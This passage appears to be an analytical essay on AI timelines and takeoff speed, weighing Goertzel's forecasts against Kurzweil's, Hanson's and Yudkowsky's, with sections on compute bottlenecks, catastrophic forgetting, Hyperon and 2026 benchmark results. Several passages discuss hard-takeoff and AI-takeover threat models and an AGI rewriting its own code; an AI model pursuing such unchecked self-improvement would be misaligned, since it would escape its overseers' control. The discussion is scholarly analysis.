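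Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) hold a position close to More's in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they are more interested in what to do about it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation depends more on human and organisational change than on what the models can do. Their main example is medicine, where some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle but think it is wrong to end the discussion there. They ask whether computer models could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

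Kelly's argument tends to merge two kinds of delay, procedural and biological. A government can shorten the time a trial spends waiting for approval, but not the time a tumour takes to come back. Nobody has measured how much of a typical ten-year drug programme each kind of delay would take up under the best possible rules. If most of it is procedural, very capable AI combined with political will could speed up medicine severalfold. If most of it is biological, Kelly's "not much" remains a good description of the first day, and perhaps of the first few years.

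### Where AI research falls

The value of p for AI research matters most for an intelligence explosion. AI experiments consist of training and testing models, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or follow patients. They can also shorten a training run by using more chips, which isn't possible for a study that has to wait for mice to age. If the work divides well, a run that takes a thousand chips ten days might take ten thousand chips little more than one day.

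Chips are scarce, and factories and power stations take years to build. If AI agents propose a hundred times as many experiments for the same computers, most of the proposals will wait in a queue, like the hypotheses in Codreanu and colleagues' survey.

AI already does much of the thinking at Anthropic. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. AI either led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI had made progress there 1.7 times faster, which gives a rough check on p. Under Amdahl's law, AI's share of the work must have previously taken at least 41 per cent of the time (1 − 1/1.7) to produce that speed-up, even if AI did it instantly. This assumes that AI only made existing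 tasks faster. If it also chose better experiments, the share could be smaller.

Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They see a widening gap between open-ended work and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly. Both findings can be true, since Claude may lead a quarter of the tasks at a company where people still decide which tasks are worth doing. If people must keep making that decision, it will be one of the slow steps that remain, along with the wait for computers.

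Unlike chemistry and medicine, AI research can produce results that speed up its own experiments. A better theory of ageing doesn't shorten the wait for mice to age, but volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun made training so much faster that researchers can test more than twenty new ideas on a small model in the time that one used to take. In the formula, r therefore rises as the research succeeds. Gains on small models don't always carry over to the largest ones, which still need enormous amounts of computing, so nobody knows how far the process can go before the supply of chips limits it.

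## Goertzel's disagreement with Kurzweil over the timetable

Goertzel's main disagreement with Kurzweil is also about how quickly AI can speed up AI research. Goertzel accepts 2029 for human-level AI, though for years he argued that it could come much sooner if somebody funded the work. He thinks the 16 years Kurzweil allows between human-level AI and the singularity in 2045 is far too long. Goertzel's early dates for human-level AI have passed, but nobody can test the 16-year estimate until it exists.

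### Dates with a condition attached

In 2007 Goertzel published a paper on Kurzweil's book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. A year earlier, in the same journal, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that Kurzweil offered no proof that AI would succeed. Goertzel agreed that Kurzweil had not proved this, but thought the prospect plausible enough for AI researchers to take seriously.

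Goertzel differed from Kurzweil mainly over how to build a mind. In a lecture, Goertzel (2007) said that nobody understood the brain's higher functions well enough to copy them, and guessed that copying would take until around 2040. He thought researchers could build one much sooner by designing it with the methods of computer science, and suggested 2020 if somebody funded a concerted effort. He said his own program, Novamente, might do it in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right".

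At the time, Goertzel's team had written about 40 per cent of Novamente. The team's three full-time members were teaching a simulated figure in a video-game world to play fetch, so a great deal would have had to go right. Goertzel acknowledged in the lecture that it is easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft couldn't say how long its next version of Windows would take.

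Goertzel put the condition in the title of a talk listed in the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at that year's summit he recalled a 2006 talk in which he had promised ten years, and said he had seven left. He was therefore counting down to a fixed year, 2016, rather than always naming a date a decade away. Goertzel now remembers the talks as being about human-level AGI. He may have used both titles, but a positive singularity is a much bolder promise than human-level AGI.

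Goertzel later dropped the condition. He joked to the World Economic Forum (2018) that human-level AI would arrive on 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, and that he would delay it until then for the party. At a conference in Panama in early 2024, he said seriously that it was quite plausible within three to eight years. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) gave 2027–28 as his best guess. Later that year he told Shapira that 2029 was still a good estimate.

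| When | What he expected | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2009 | A positive singularity | 2016 | That "we really, really try" |
| 2007 | AGI through Novamente | 2012 | Enough funding, and no mishaps |
| 2007 | AGI through computer science | 2020 | A concerted, funded effort |
| 2018 | Human-level AI | 8 December 2026 | None (a joke) |
| 2024 | Human-level AGI | 2027 to 2032 | None |
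| January 2026 | Human-level AGI | 2027–28 | None |
| Later in 2026 | Human-level AGI | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | None |

The early rows aren't very consistent. A singularity in 2016 would have come before AGI in 2020, unless "really, really" trying meant a much larger effort than he had in mind in the lecture. His dates have hardly changed since 2024.

### Whether money would have helped

In March 2009 Goertzel put the question of effort to 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers working towards general intelligence. He ran the survey with the risk researcher Seth Baum and his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists eleven academics, six of them doctoral students. Eight other respondents came from independent AI organisations, technology organisations and large companies, and the remaining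 two were a nonprofit administrator and a patent lawyer. All but four of the 21 did AI research.

Respondents to the questionnaire estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to seem human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science of Nobel quality, and surpassing people altogether. They gave a best guess and a range, then answered again assuming AGI research would receive $100 billion a year.

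The median respondent gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. The imaginary billions changed the dates by only a few years. (Because of a typing error, the question sometimes offered $1 billion instead.)

Several respondents thought very heavy funding would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to administration and making money. Many said progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. Some mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded national programme of the 1980s that committed to one approach and failed. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic version of the survey report, reported that respondents were particularly sceptical about spending concentrated on a few approaches.

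This is awkward for Goertzel because the respondents were trying to build AGI and mostly expected it within decades, yet did not think an all-out effort would bring it much closer. As he and his co-authors pointed out, they also stood to gain from the money, so their doubts were probably sincere. Twenty-one people at one conference is a small sample, and AI Impacts suspects they were unusually optimistic about dates, but it is hard to see why that optimism would make them pessimistic about what funding could achieve.

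The funding has since arrived, with Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spending roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. In the same year, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. This result came well before 2040, although survey respondents who asked about the test were encouraged to think of a harder, one-hour version.

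But most of the money came after the breakthrough. Eight researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and spending took off only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The respondents seem to have correctly predicted who would make the breakthrough but misjudged how much people could then achieve with more money.

Hardware was less of an obstacle to a crash programme succeeding by 2016 than it might seem. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia's top AI chip of 2016, the P100, could perform at most about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. A million of them running at 30 per cent of that speed would have finished the job in about 39 days. At $10,000 each, the chips would have cost $10 billion, which is about twelve times Nvidia's data-centre sales that year but only a tenth of one year's funding in the survey question.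 However, nobody in 2016 knew what to run on those chips. More money might have helped researchers find out sooner, or it might have paid for a larger failure like the Fifth Generation project.

### Whether a conditional forecast can fail

When Shapira suggested that he had been a decade early, Goertzel answered that the species hadn't tried then but was trying now, with huge companies building AGI and governments making policy for it. Shapira then asked how Kurzweil had known that people would try just hard enough for 2029. Goertzel replied that Kurzweil's data already reflected how people behave. He said investors put serious money into a technology only once somebody has shown that it works, and this habit was "baked in" to the curves.

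The two statements are compatible. Kurzweil was forecasting what would happen if investors behaved as usual, and Goertzel what would happen if they didn't. If investors behave as usual and Kurzweil's date proves right, that won't show that Goertzel was wrong.

Today's AI spending is harder to fit into this disagreement. If it is the usual rush into a proven technology, Kurzweil's curves already allow for it, and humanity is still not trying in the sense Goertzel meant in 2006. If it is the extraordinary effort he wanted, AGI should arrive ahead of the curves. Goertzel's guess of 2027–28 slightly favors the second reading, while Kurzweil's date of 2029 does not.

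He also gives the curves too much credit. Kurzweil's hardware curve shows how much computing a fixed sum buys. It reflects what chip makers invest, but not how much anyone will spend on training a single model. AI companies got this far by spending billions, whereas Kurzweil had pictured one inexpensive machine (see "How dated predictions have turned out"). Nobody could have predicted that spending from a chart of price per calculation.

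A forecast of the form "if we try, then AGI within ten years" is wrong only if people try and AGI doesn't arrive in that time. If they never try, the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted. Testing it therefore requires a definition of trying, but the talk titles specified no sum of money, number of researchers or starting date. Goertzel could easily have supplied a sum, since he had asked about $100 billion a year in his own survey.

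Goertzel has now more or less given a starting date for his claim about effort. He says the people who control resources began to try when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which puts the ten-year mark at November 2032. That year is also the last in the range he gave Shapira. If companies keep spending and nobody has built human-level AGI by the end of 2032, the claim will have failed as clearly as such a claim can.

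He thinks much of the money pays for the wrong work, such as "multiple replicas of ChatGPT", so he could still explain a failure by saying that people had tried hard at something else. Success by 2032 wouldn't vindicate the old talks, because a ten-year effort that began in 2022 had far better chips and far more text to learn from than one that began in 2006.

### Goertzel's changing view of takeoff

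Goertzel has become more confident over the years about the speed of takeoff. His fullest early statement on it came out of a quarrel with the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), the research group around Yudkowsky. The institute had helped fund OpenCog, the open-source project that grew out of Novamente, and Goertzel for a time held the title of director of research at the institute. Then some of the institute's followers began telling him that his work might kill everyone.

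Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very likely end the human race. He said he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from things he had heard and read:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
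2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from anything but a provably safe design would probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he told Shapira in 2026 that it is beside the point because engineers don't pick minds at random. He accepted much less of the rest. He wrote that human values have always changed, and he considered them fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat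 gradual.

Goertzel's practical programme depended on AGI advancing gradually. He wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' helpers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and only then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. If a takeoff could start from one of the toddlers, no stage of this plan would be safe. The institute instead proposed proving a design safe in advance. Goertzel doubted that anyone could do this for a practical system, partly because nobody can turn "friendly to people" into a precise mathematical goal.

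Two years later, Goertzel was still non-committal about whether the takeoff after AGI would be slow or hard. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), his discussion with the institute's director, began with a list of agreed points, one of which left the question open.

By 2026 Goertzel expected a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of human-level AGI. He told Shapira that he had warned Kurzweil at the time of the 2005 book that it underestimated growth in this phase. If so, his 2010 essay was much more guarded than his private opinion.

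### Sixteen years or one

Goertzel expects such speed partly because programmers have never optimised the layers of software on an ordinary computer nearly as well as a very capable machine could. A human-level AGI that rewrote its own code should therefore use its existing hardware ten to a hundred times more efficiently. Over another year or two, small changes to chip factories might add a further factor of about a hundred. After that, the machine might invent a new kind of hardware. He says months instead of a week only because an AGI might be careful about altering its own mind, as he would be about altering his own brain.

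As a rough comparison, suppose Kurzweil's 16 years bring a billionfold gain, the multiple he uses to define 2045. A billion is about 2³⁰, so this would take 30 doublings, or one every 6.4 months. A tenfold gain in a year takes one doubling every 3.6 months, and a hundredfold gain in a year takes one every 1.8 months.

| Time after human-level AI | Kurzweil's average pace | Goertzel's low figure | Goertzel's high figure |
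|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.7-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 3 years | 49-fold | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 16 years | 1 billion-fold | — | — |

The gap is smaller than the contrast between months and decades suggests. At Kurzweil's pace, a thousandfold gain takes 5.3 years and a ten-thousandfold gain takes 7.1 years. Better software and chips would therefore put AI about two to four years ahead of Kurzweil's schedule. If the ordinary hardware trend also continued and multiplied these gains, the lead would be closer to five to seven years. Going from a ten-thousandfold gain to a billionfold gain would take a further factor of 100,000, which Goertzel can only hope new hardware will provide.

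Goertzel could fairly reply that he never predicted a billionfold increase. He speaks of AI that is "way superhuman", and AI Impacts found no reason why a singularity should require Kurzweil's multiple. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as a singularity. Both sets of figures also measure computing or efficiency. A machine that runs a hundred times more efficiently can run a hundred copies of itself or think faster, but nobody knows how much more intelligent that makes it.

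A small piece of evidence about self-modification comes from Goertzel's recent work on OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that can rewrite its own code while it talks to a user. The agent occasionally breaks itself, so his team now has it make a clone and test each change on the clone first. Such testing takes time, and it takes longer when a mistake would do more harm. Goertzel considers the period between AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous, and he fears an arms race in which rival governments rush their machines through it. His figure of six to twelve months therefore partly reflects how he hopes people and machines will behave.

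### Hanson's case for a slower takeoff

Goertzel told Shapira that on this question he had been "more of the foom mentality", as Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson used to put it. "Foom" is slang for a takeoff in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind. A listener would think from this remark that Hanson believed in foom, but he argued against it. Goertzel may have meant only that the two men made the word familiar, and his own 2010 essay lists Hanson among those who reject the Scary Idea.

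Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter in a long series of blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson mainly argued that ability grows through many small innovations, most of them pieces of knowledge rather than better designs for a mind. Innovators also copy, buy and sell one another's work, so a small part of the world depends on the rest for ideas, parts and customers, and seldom outgrows it for long.

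One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped his team would use its tools to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. The tools were excellent and other people adopted them, but his laboratory never got far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that the human brain had stayed the same throughout all earlier economic growth, whereas an AI would be improving its own ability to invent. He argued that humans had evolved from their common ancestor with chimpanzees in only a few million years, with a brain that grew only three or four times as large, yet the change made an enormous difference. He compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom set off only slightly more than one other, which was enough for the reaction to keep growing.

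Hanson thought that once people could copy human brains into computers, the whole economy might double every few weeks or months. He doubted that one project would cause this growth alone.

Later developments in AI support parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, started from the rules of chess in 2017 and surpassed the best existing program within hours by playing against itself, though few human activities have such clear rules or allow such easy practice. On whether one project will get far ahead of the others, the evidence so far favours Hanson. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November 2026, so neither seems far ahead. METR's estimate that AI has sped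 up AI research at Anthropic supports Yudkowsky, because it shows an early stage of the feedback he described.

The software rewriting Goertzel describes could happen inside one company, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the chip improvements could not. A wafer takes around three months to pass through a modern chip factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Goertzel assumes only modest changes to existing factories, so a timetable of a year or two isn't absurd, but it leaves little room for mistakes.

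### Whether computing power limits self-improvement

Software has a possible bottleneck of its own. An AGI that rewrites its code has to test the changes, and tests use computers. Economists describe such cases by asking how well one input can replace another. Let L be the amount of thinking that goes into research and C the amount of computing, both set at 1 today and given equal weight. If they replace each other poorly, the pace of research might be

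1/(0.5/L + 0.5/C)

which is Amdahl's law with p at one half. If they replace each other well, it might be

(0.5√L + 0.5√C)²

If AI increased the amount of thinking a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, the effect on research speed would depend on how well thinking can replace computing. If it is a poor replacement, research would run slightly less than twice as fast, and more thinking could never raise it above double the original speed. If it is a good replacement, research would run 266 times as fast.

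Past progress gives an idea of the speedup Goertzel's timetable requires. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiments, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, if the gains from data and model design multiply. Measured in doublings per year, a tenfold gain in one year would be 3.6 times as fast, and a hundredfold gain 7.3 times as fast. An AGI should easily reach either rate if thinking can substitute for computing power. Otherwise, even the tenfold gain would have to wait for more chips.

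Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether thinking and computing can replace each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, they found that the two can. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier models, they found that the two cannot. The answer seems to depend on whether researchers can learn what they need from small tests that use little computing power, and data on four companies over ten years are too limited to settle it.

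*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is less encouraging for Goertzel. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the individual improvements they tested or found in the literature together account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. An AGI confined to its existing hardware would get little from such an improvement. To become a hundred times more efficient in one year without it, the AGI would have to make more progress than people made through those individual improvements between 2012 and 2023.

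A tenfold gain looks easier. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun made training 33 times faster in about two years, though only on one small model and one set of machines.

### The forecast of January 2026 and Goertzel's stake

One of Goertzel's short-range forecasts has come true. In January 2026 he expected AI to contribute that year to long-unsolved problems in mathematics, "possibly including progress on challenges like the Clay Millennium Prize problems". In November, as VentureBeat reported, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, which went well beyond the progress he had forecast.

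How much credit he deserves depends on what probability he meant by "possibly". If he meant 50 per cent, his Brier score is 0.25, and if he meant 10 per cent, it is 0.81, which is poor. If no Clay problem had been solved, nobody could have faulted him for saying "possibly". The rest of the forecast was safe, because AI systems had already helped with some lesser open problems by then. Most of the other items on his list, such as art that surprises its makers, are too vague to score.

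Goertzel has a financial stake in the larger forecast. He is chief executive of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, formed through a merger of his company SingularityNET and other blockchain projects. The alliance's digital token had a market value of $541 million when Shapira interviewed him, and SingularityNET can pay developers from a reserve of tokens. He is also raising money for a new venture, OpenBGI. He imagines customers paying perhaps $500 a month for professional access, with the payments converted into tokens behind the scenes.

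Goertzel's systems compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so he gains if people believe that AGI is near and that language models alone won't achieve it. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everybody's research, he said yes, because he thinks he can reach AGI before the large companies. He also stood to gain from the condition he had set earlier. He ended the 2009 talk by telling the audience that the singularity needed money and C++ programmers, and his Novamente system was written in C++.

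OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar interest in early dates, and that interest doesn't make Goertzel's date wrong. He has accepted 2029 since Kurzweil's book came out, long before he had a crypto token to sell. He also co-wrote a survey in which his colleagues doubted that funding would help.

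## Goertzel's case that language models alone will not become general intelligence

Goertzel stands to gain if language models can't reach AGI by themselves, but he also has an engineering argument that they can't. He thinks the models lack several abilities that a general intelligence needs, and that companies won't supply them by making the models bigger and attaching a few tools. He made this argument in 2023 and restated it in 2026. The models changed a great deal in between, so parts of the argument can now be tested.

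### Narrow AI with a very wide scope

Narrow AI does particular tasks, and people usually have to reprogram it when the task or setting changes. In *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, an interview on the Digital Disruption podcast, Goertzel said that AGI can make leaps beyond what people have taught it, roughly as well as a person can.

Language models don't fit neatly into either narrow or general AI. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) proposed calling them "closed-scope" AI. Their scope is the set of tasks that people have described or carried out on the internet, which is much wider than any one person's range, so the models look general. But that scope is limited to what people knew when the model was trained. People have worked out how to do many tasks now on the internet that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago.

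The distinction is useful but hard to apply. The internet contains a vast number of mathematical proofs, and Goertzel's definition doesn't settle whether a proof of an open conjecture is inside the scope, because proving things is a familiar task, or outside it, because nobody had found that proof.

Goertzel thinks closed-scope systems can still be capable. In the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, he said language models could take over about 95 per cent of human jobs, because most jobs need no fundamental creativity.

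### The weaknesses of 2023 and 2026

In his 2023 paper on GPT-4, Llama and similar models, Goertzel argued that gradually improving these models would not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power.

Goertzel traced many of the faults of language models to the way companies train them. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, so when it lacks the true answer it tends to produce something that resembles one. When one user asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematics of lists, it made up five, with links. When Goertzel's group asked Llama for modern classical music that was not by Steve Reich, two of its five suggestions were by Reich. When asked for music without vocals, GPT-4 listed well-known songs. Goertzel pointed out that GPT-4 had never heard any music and had learned only from what people write about it.

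Goertzel thought the creativity problem had the same cause. When he asked GPT-4 for a poem in the style of the Beat poets, it produced tidy rhymes, and it used stanzas even after he told it not to.

Goertzel also argued that errors compound in long chains of reasoning. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, an argument of 100 steps has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being right throughout. He wrote that it felt "very intuitively clear" that no variation on the transformer would reach the level of PhD research in such reasoning. At the time, the best systems scored at most 36 per cent on SciBench, a set of university science problems.

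That was a mistake. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's full design, so Goertzel could say it is no longer just a variation on the transformer. But in his own paper he counted a system with added tools as a language model if the model did most of the work and coordinated the rest.

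Tools that check a model's work explain part of the improvement. If a program catches every wrong step and the model gets three independent tries at each step, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6 per cent to 98.8 per cent. This may also explain why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work.

By 2026 Goertzel agreed that companies had filled some of the gaps. The table gives his account to Shapira.

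| Gap | What companies have added | What he thinks is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in observed reality | Code interpreters and proof checkers | Grounding in the model's own reasoning |
| Memory | Stores that carry notes from one session to the next | Memory of past events and long-term knowledge, closely tied to reasoning |
| Creativity | Little, because automating the economy doesn't need much | Ideas that do more than recombine old ones |
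| Continual learning | Searchable stores, and a new model every so often | A system that keeps learning while people use it |

Goertzel was not convinced that scale alone explained recent progress in AI. He cited the accidental release of about 600,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he described as full of hand-made symbolic machinery. The leak shows that a good product needs a lot of software around the model, but not how much of that software contributes to the system's intelligence, since any commercial program also needs code for menus, permissions and error messages.

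### Catastrophic forgetting

Goertzel thinks that, of the four gaps, scale is least likely to close the one in continual learning. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill as it learns a new one. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it lost the ability to add one.

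It happens because a network keeps all its skills in the same weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. A network with only two weights is enough to show it. Its answer to the inputs x₁ and x₂ is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and after each example, training changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ

where t is the correct answer and η a small number that sets the speed of learning. In task A the inputs are 1 and 1, and the correct answer is 2. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0, and the correct answer is 3.

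| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After further training on B alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on A and B together | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on B raises w₁ from 1 to 3 because this corrects the error on B. Task A relies on the same weight, so its answer goes from right to wrong, and there are no examples of A to correct it. The last row shows that the network had the capacity for both tasks, but it had to be trained on examples of both in the same period.

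Companies therefore train a model on a very wide mix of text in one long run, then freeze its weights and release it. The model can use the text in a conversation, but its weights don't change, whereas a brain keeps learning while it is in use. To teach the model something permanently, the company has to train it further, with enough old material to preserve its existing skills, and release a new version. Goertzel told Digital Disruption that this is why there is a GPT-4 and then a GPT-5 instead of one digital mind that keeps learning.

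Goertzel blames backpropagation, the standard training method, which at large scale adjusts a whole network at once. He prefers predictive coding, in which each unit learns from signals close to it, so that a system could update one part without retraining the rest. Academic papers report that predictive coding often works better than backpropagation, but nobody had made it work at a very large scale when he gave the interview. A team at his organisations is trying to do so.

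The two-weight network suggests that this may not be enough. Its learning rule is already local, since each weight changes according to its own input and the error, but the network still forgets. Predictive coding might still reduce interference in deeper networks, but as long as skills share weights, the old skills need protection. Ordinary training also has partial remedies. DeepMind researchers showed in 2017 that a network forgets less if training slows changes to the weights that matter most for its earlier tasks.

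How much a model is limited by not learning after training depends on the work. A model that assists lawyers can look up a law that parliament passed last week. Written notes seem less likely to replace the judgement a scientist develops over two years with a difficult experiment, because much of it never gets written down.

### A language model inside a larger loop

Goertzel would keep the language model, but in a supporting role. He described it to Shapira as an "amazing knowledge oracle" that the main thinking process queries. His design for that process is Hyperon, the successor to the OpenCog software that grew out of Novamente.

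Hyperon's core is the Atomspace, a store of nodes and links. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), the Atomspace goes back to Novamente, while MeTTa, the programming language that works on it, is new. The Atomspace is a metagraph, meaning a link can connect other links as well as nodes, so it can store the statement that cats eat fish along with how certain that statement is. MeTTa programs are stored there too, so the system can examine and rewrite its own procedures as it would any other knowledge.

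Several methods share the store. One draws logical conclusions from uncertain premises, another evolves small programs by trial and selection, and another blends concepts to form new ones. A language model connects to them by translating between ordinary language and MeTTa. In 2023, Goertzel proposed a loop in which the model writes text, the system turns it into logic and reasons about it, and the conclusions are turned back into ordinary language to train the model.

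This design deals with one kind of forgetting, because adding a new fact to the Atomspace doesn't overwrite an old one. It helps less with skills that remain in the attached model's weights, which each round of retraining could still overwrite.

The language model in turn can supply common knowledge in bulk. In the 1980s, researchers typed this knowledge in by hand, one formula at a time, which severely limited symbolic AI. Goertzel considered the approach hopeless even then, because there is too much common knowledge and most of it is vague. Hyperon still needs a good way to check the language model's output, because the logic engine may reason carefully from a fact the model invented.

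### What OpenCog and Hyperon have demonstrated

The results so far are small. In an interview with Digital Disruption after GPT-5 came out in 2025, Goertzel said the conferences he organises had produced no amazing products. Five years earlier, they had included almost no practical demonstrations. By the time of the interview, one group had used a method for reasoning under uncertainty to steer a small robot, and members of his own team had used a probabilistic logic engine to generate new hypotheses from a biology database. He said nobody had yet scaled up these methods. His agent OmegaClaw, which tests code changes on a clone of itself, is also experimental.

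Goertzel's explanation is that neural networks once looked just as unpromising. In the mid-1990s he needed about three hours on a fast workstation to train one with roughly 35 neurons. He also recalled that in the same decade he calculated the best population sizes for evolutionary algorithms and found them orders of magnitude too large for the computers of the day. Nvidia later built software that made neural networks easy to run on its chips, and no other approach to AI had anything comparable. Goertzel spent much of the three years before the interview building such software for Hyperon.

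This is a fair reason not to dismiss the approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach works. Neural networks attracted huge investment only after 2012, when they began to win public contests by wide margins. Goertzel and his colleagues have been developing Novamente and its successors for over twenty years. A similar win by one of these systems would strengthen his case more than finding further faults in ChatGPT.

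### What memory did for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most direct evidence on how important memory is. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and then plan. People can solve all of the games, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many moves they need.

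It ran Astra in two ways. In the standard setup, the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the written notes it saves. The other setup uses OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
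| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores were therefore 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. Astra did far better on the lowest effort setting with its state kept than on the highest setting without it, and at a slightly lower cost. The tools both preserve reasoning and keep a longer record of the game, so the scores can't show which of the two made the difference. But with reasoning effort set to none, there was presumably little reasoning to preserve, which suggests that the longer record made the difference.

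Goertzel's diagnosis seems right here, since the model was losing more than a third of the available score to poor memory. His remedy seems less necessary, because OpenAI closed the gap with better record-keeping around a frozen model, without Atomspace or a new learning method. If other gaps close as easily, the people who expect scale and a few additions to be enough are right.

But the test measures only memory within a game. Astra's weights did not change during the games, so a score of 99.9 per cent is almost no evidence about continual learning. A better test of Goertzel's claim would last for months and make later tasks depend on skills as well as facts learned in earlier ones. A frozen model with a growing set of notes could then compete with people who learn in the usual way.

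It is also debatable which setup is fairer. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, but the human players didn't have to clear their minds between moves and rely on a notebook. The standard setup is good for comparing different companies' models. The other setup is closer to the conditions under which people played, and in it Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of the levels.

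Astra's notes also bear on Goertzel's case for symbolic reasoning. Astra tracked objects, positions and plans in a compact, algebra-like shorthand that it developed for each game. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He and Goertzel were right that symbols help. However, the model seems to have invented this notation itself, whereas Hyperon depends on engineers to build the symbolic part. Marcus added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the system worked or how robust the ability was.

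### Claims that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in the same briefing. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

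Neither man gave a definition this time, and the definitions in circulation differ enormously.

| Source | What would count as AGI |
|---|---|
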